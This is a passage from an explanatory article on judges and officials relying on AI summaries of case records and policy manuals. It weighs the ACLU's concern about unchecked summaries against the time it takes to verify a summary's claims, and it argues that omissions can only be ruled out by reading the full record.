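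Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* describes a similar rule at one court, where law clerks may use the AI summaries on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, to find their way around a case but may not cite them. The Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs advises users of one AI research tool to compare the tool's summaries with the full text.

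### What a proper check costs

One argument for allowing summaries under such conditions is that judges already rely on clerks' memos and lawyers' written arguments, all of which are selective. Courts are also slow and short of money. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who tracks invented citations in court cases, told Mach that AI could help courts work more efficiently and asked why only Bay Street, the home of Canada's large law firms, should benefit. Some answers also take only seconds to check. Another public defender asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington State's code and at first got a wrong answer, but with some supervision found the right section fairly quickly.

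The comparison between AI and law clerks is only partly convincing. A judge learns over months how careful a clerk is, and the clerk has usually read the file with that judge's concerns in mind. Lawyers' arguments are biased, but each side has a strong incentive to point out what the other omitted. Neither side can point out what an AI summary omitted if only the judge has seen it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), by contrast, expects that the average person won't check the original in the middle of a busy day. Its article is about Axon's tool for summarising police departments' policy manuals. Axon tells officers to consult the official policy for the most accurate information. The ACLU calls this a trap, because the product's whole appeal is that officers won't have to page through the manual. The Munich court made much the same point about Google's overviews.

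The strength of this objection depends on what the reader is checking for. A judge might have a 300-page trial record and a summary with 20 claims, each with a page reference. If each claim takes three minutes to check, the judge can check them all in an hour. Reading the record at two minutes a page takes ten hours. Checking only the claims therefore saves nine hours and should expose most contradictions and unsupported claims. But omitted material could be on any page, so a judge who wants to rule out omissions has to read all 300. Checking the claims and reading the record takes 11 hours, one more than reading the record without a summary.

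The ACLU's argument is right about omissions but too pessimistic about checking claims. For the evidence in a case, where one overlooked exhibit can change the result, full verification does require reading the document. A judge who checks only the summary's claims is trusting the model's selection of facts, and should recognise that.

Summaries are easier to defend when they are used to decide what to read, such as when a judge needs to find which of 50 earlier judgments bear on a legal point. If a summary makes an irrelevant judgment look relevant, the judge will discover the error on reading it. But a judge who is led to think a relevant judgment is irrelevant won't open it, and the error will stay hidden unless one of the lawyers cites the case.

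A judge could also read the record first and use the summary afterwards to check for anything missed. People overlook things in 300 pages too, and the summary could help by mentioning an exhibit missing from the judge's notes. This approach saves no time. If the summary differs from the judge's recollection, the judge should check the page, because the memory experiments suggest that a recollection formed a day or two earlier may already have shifted towards the summary.
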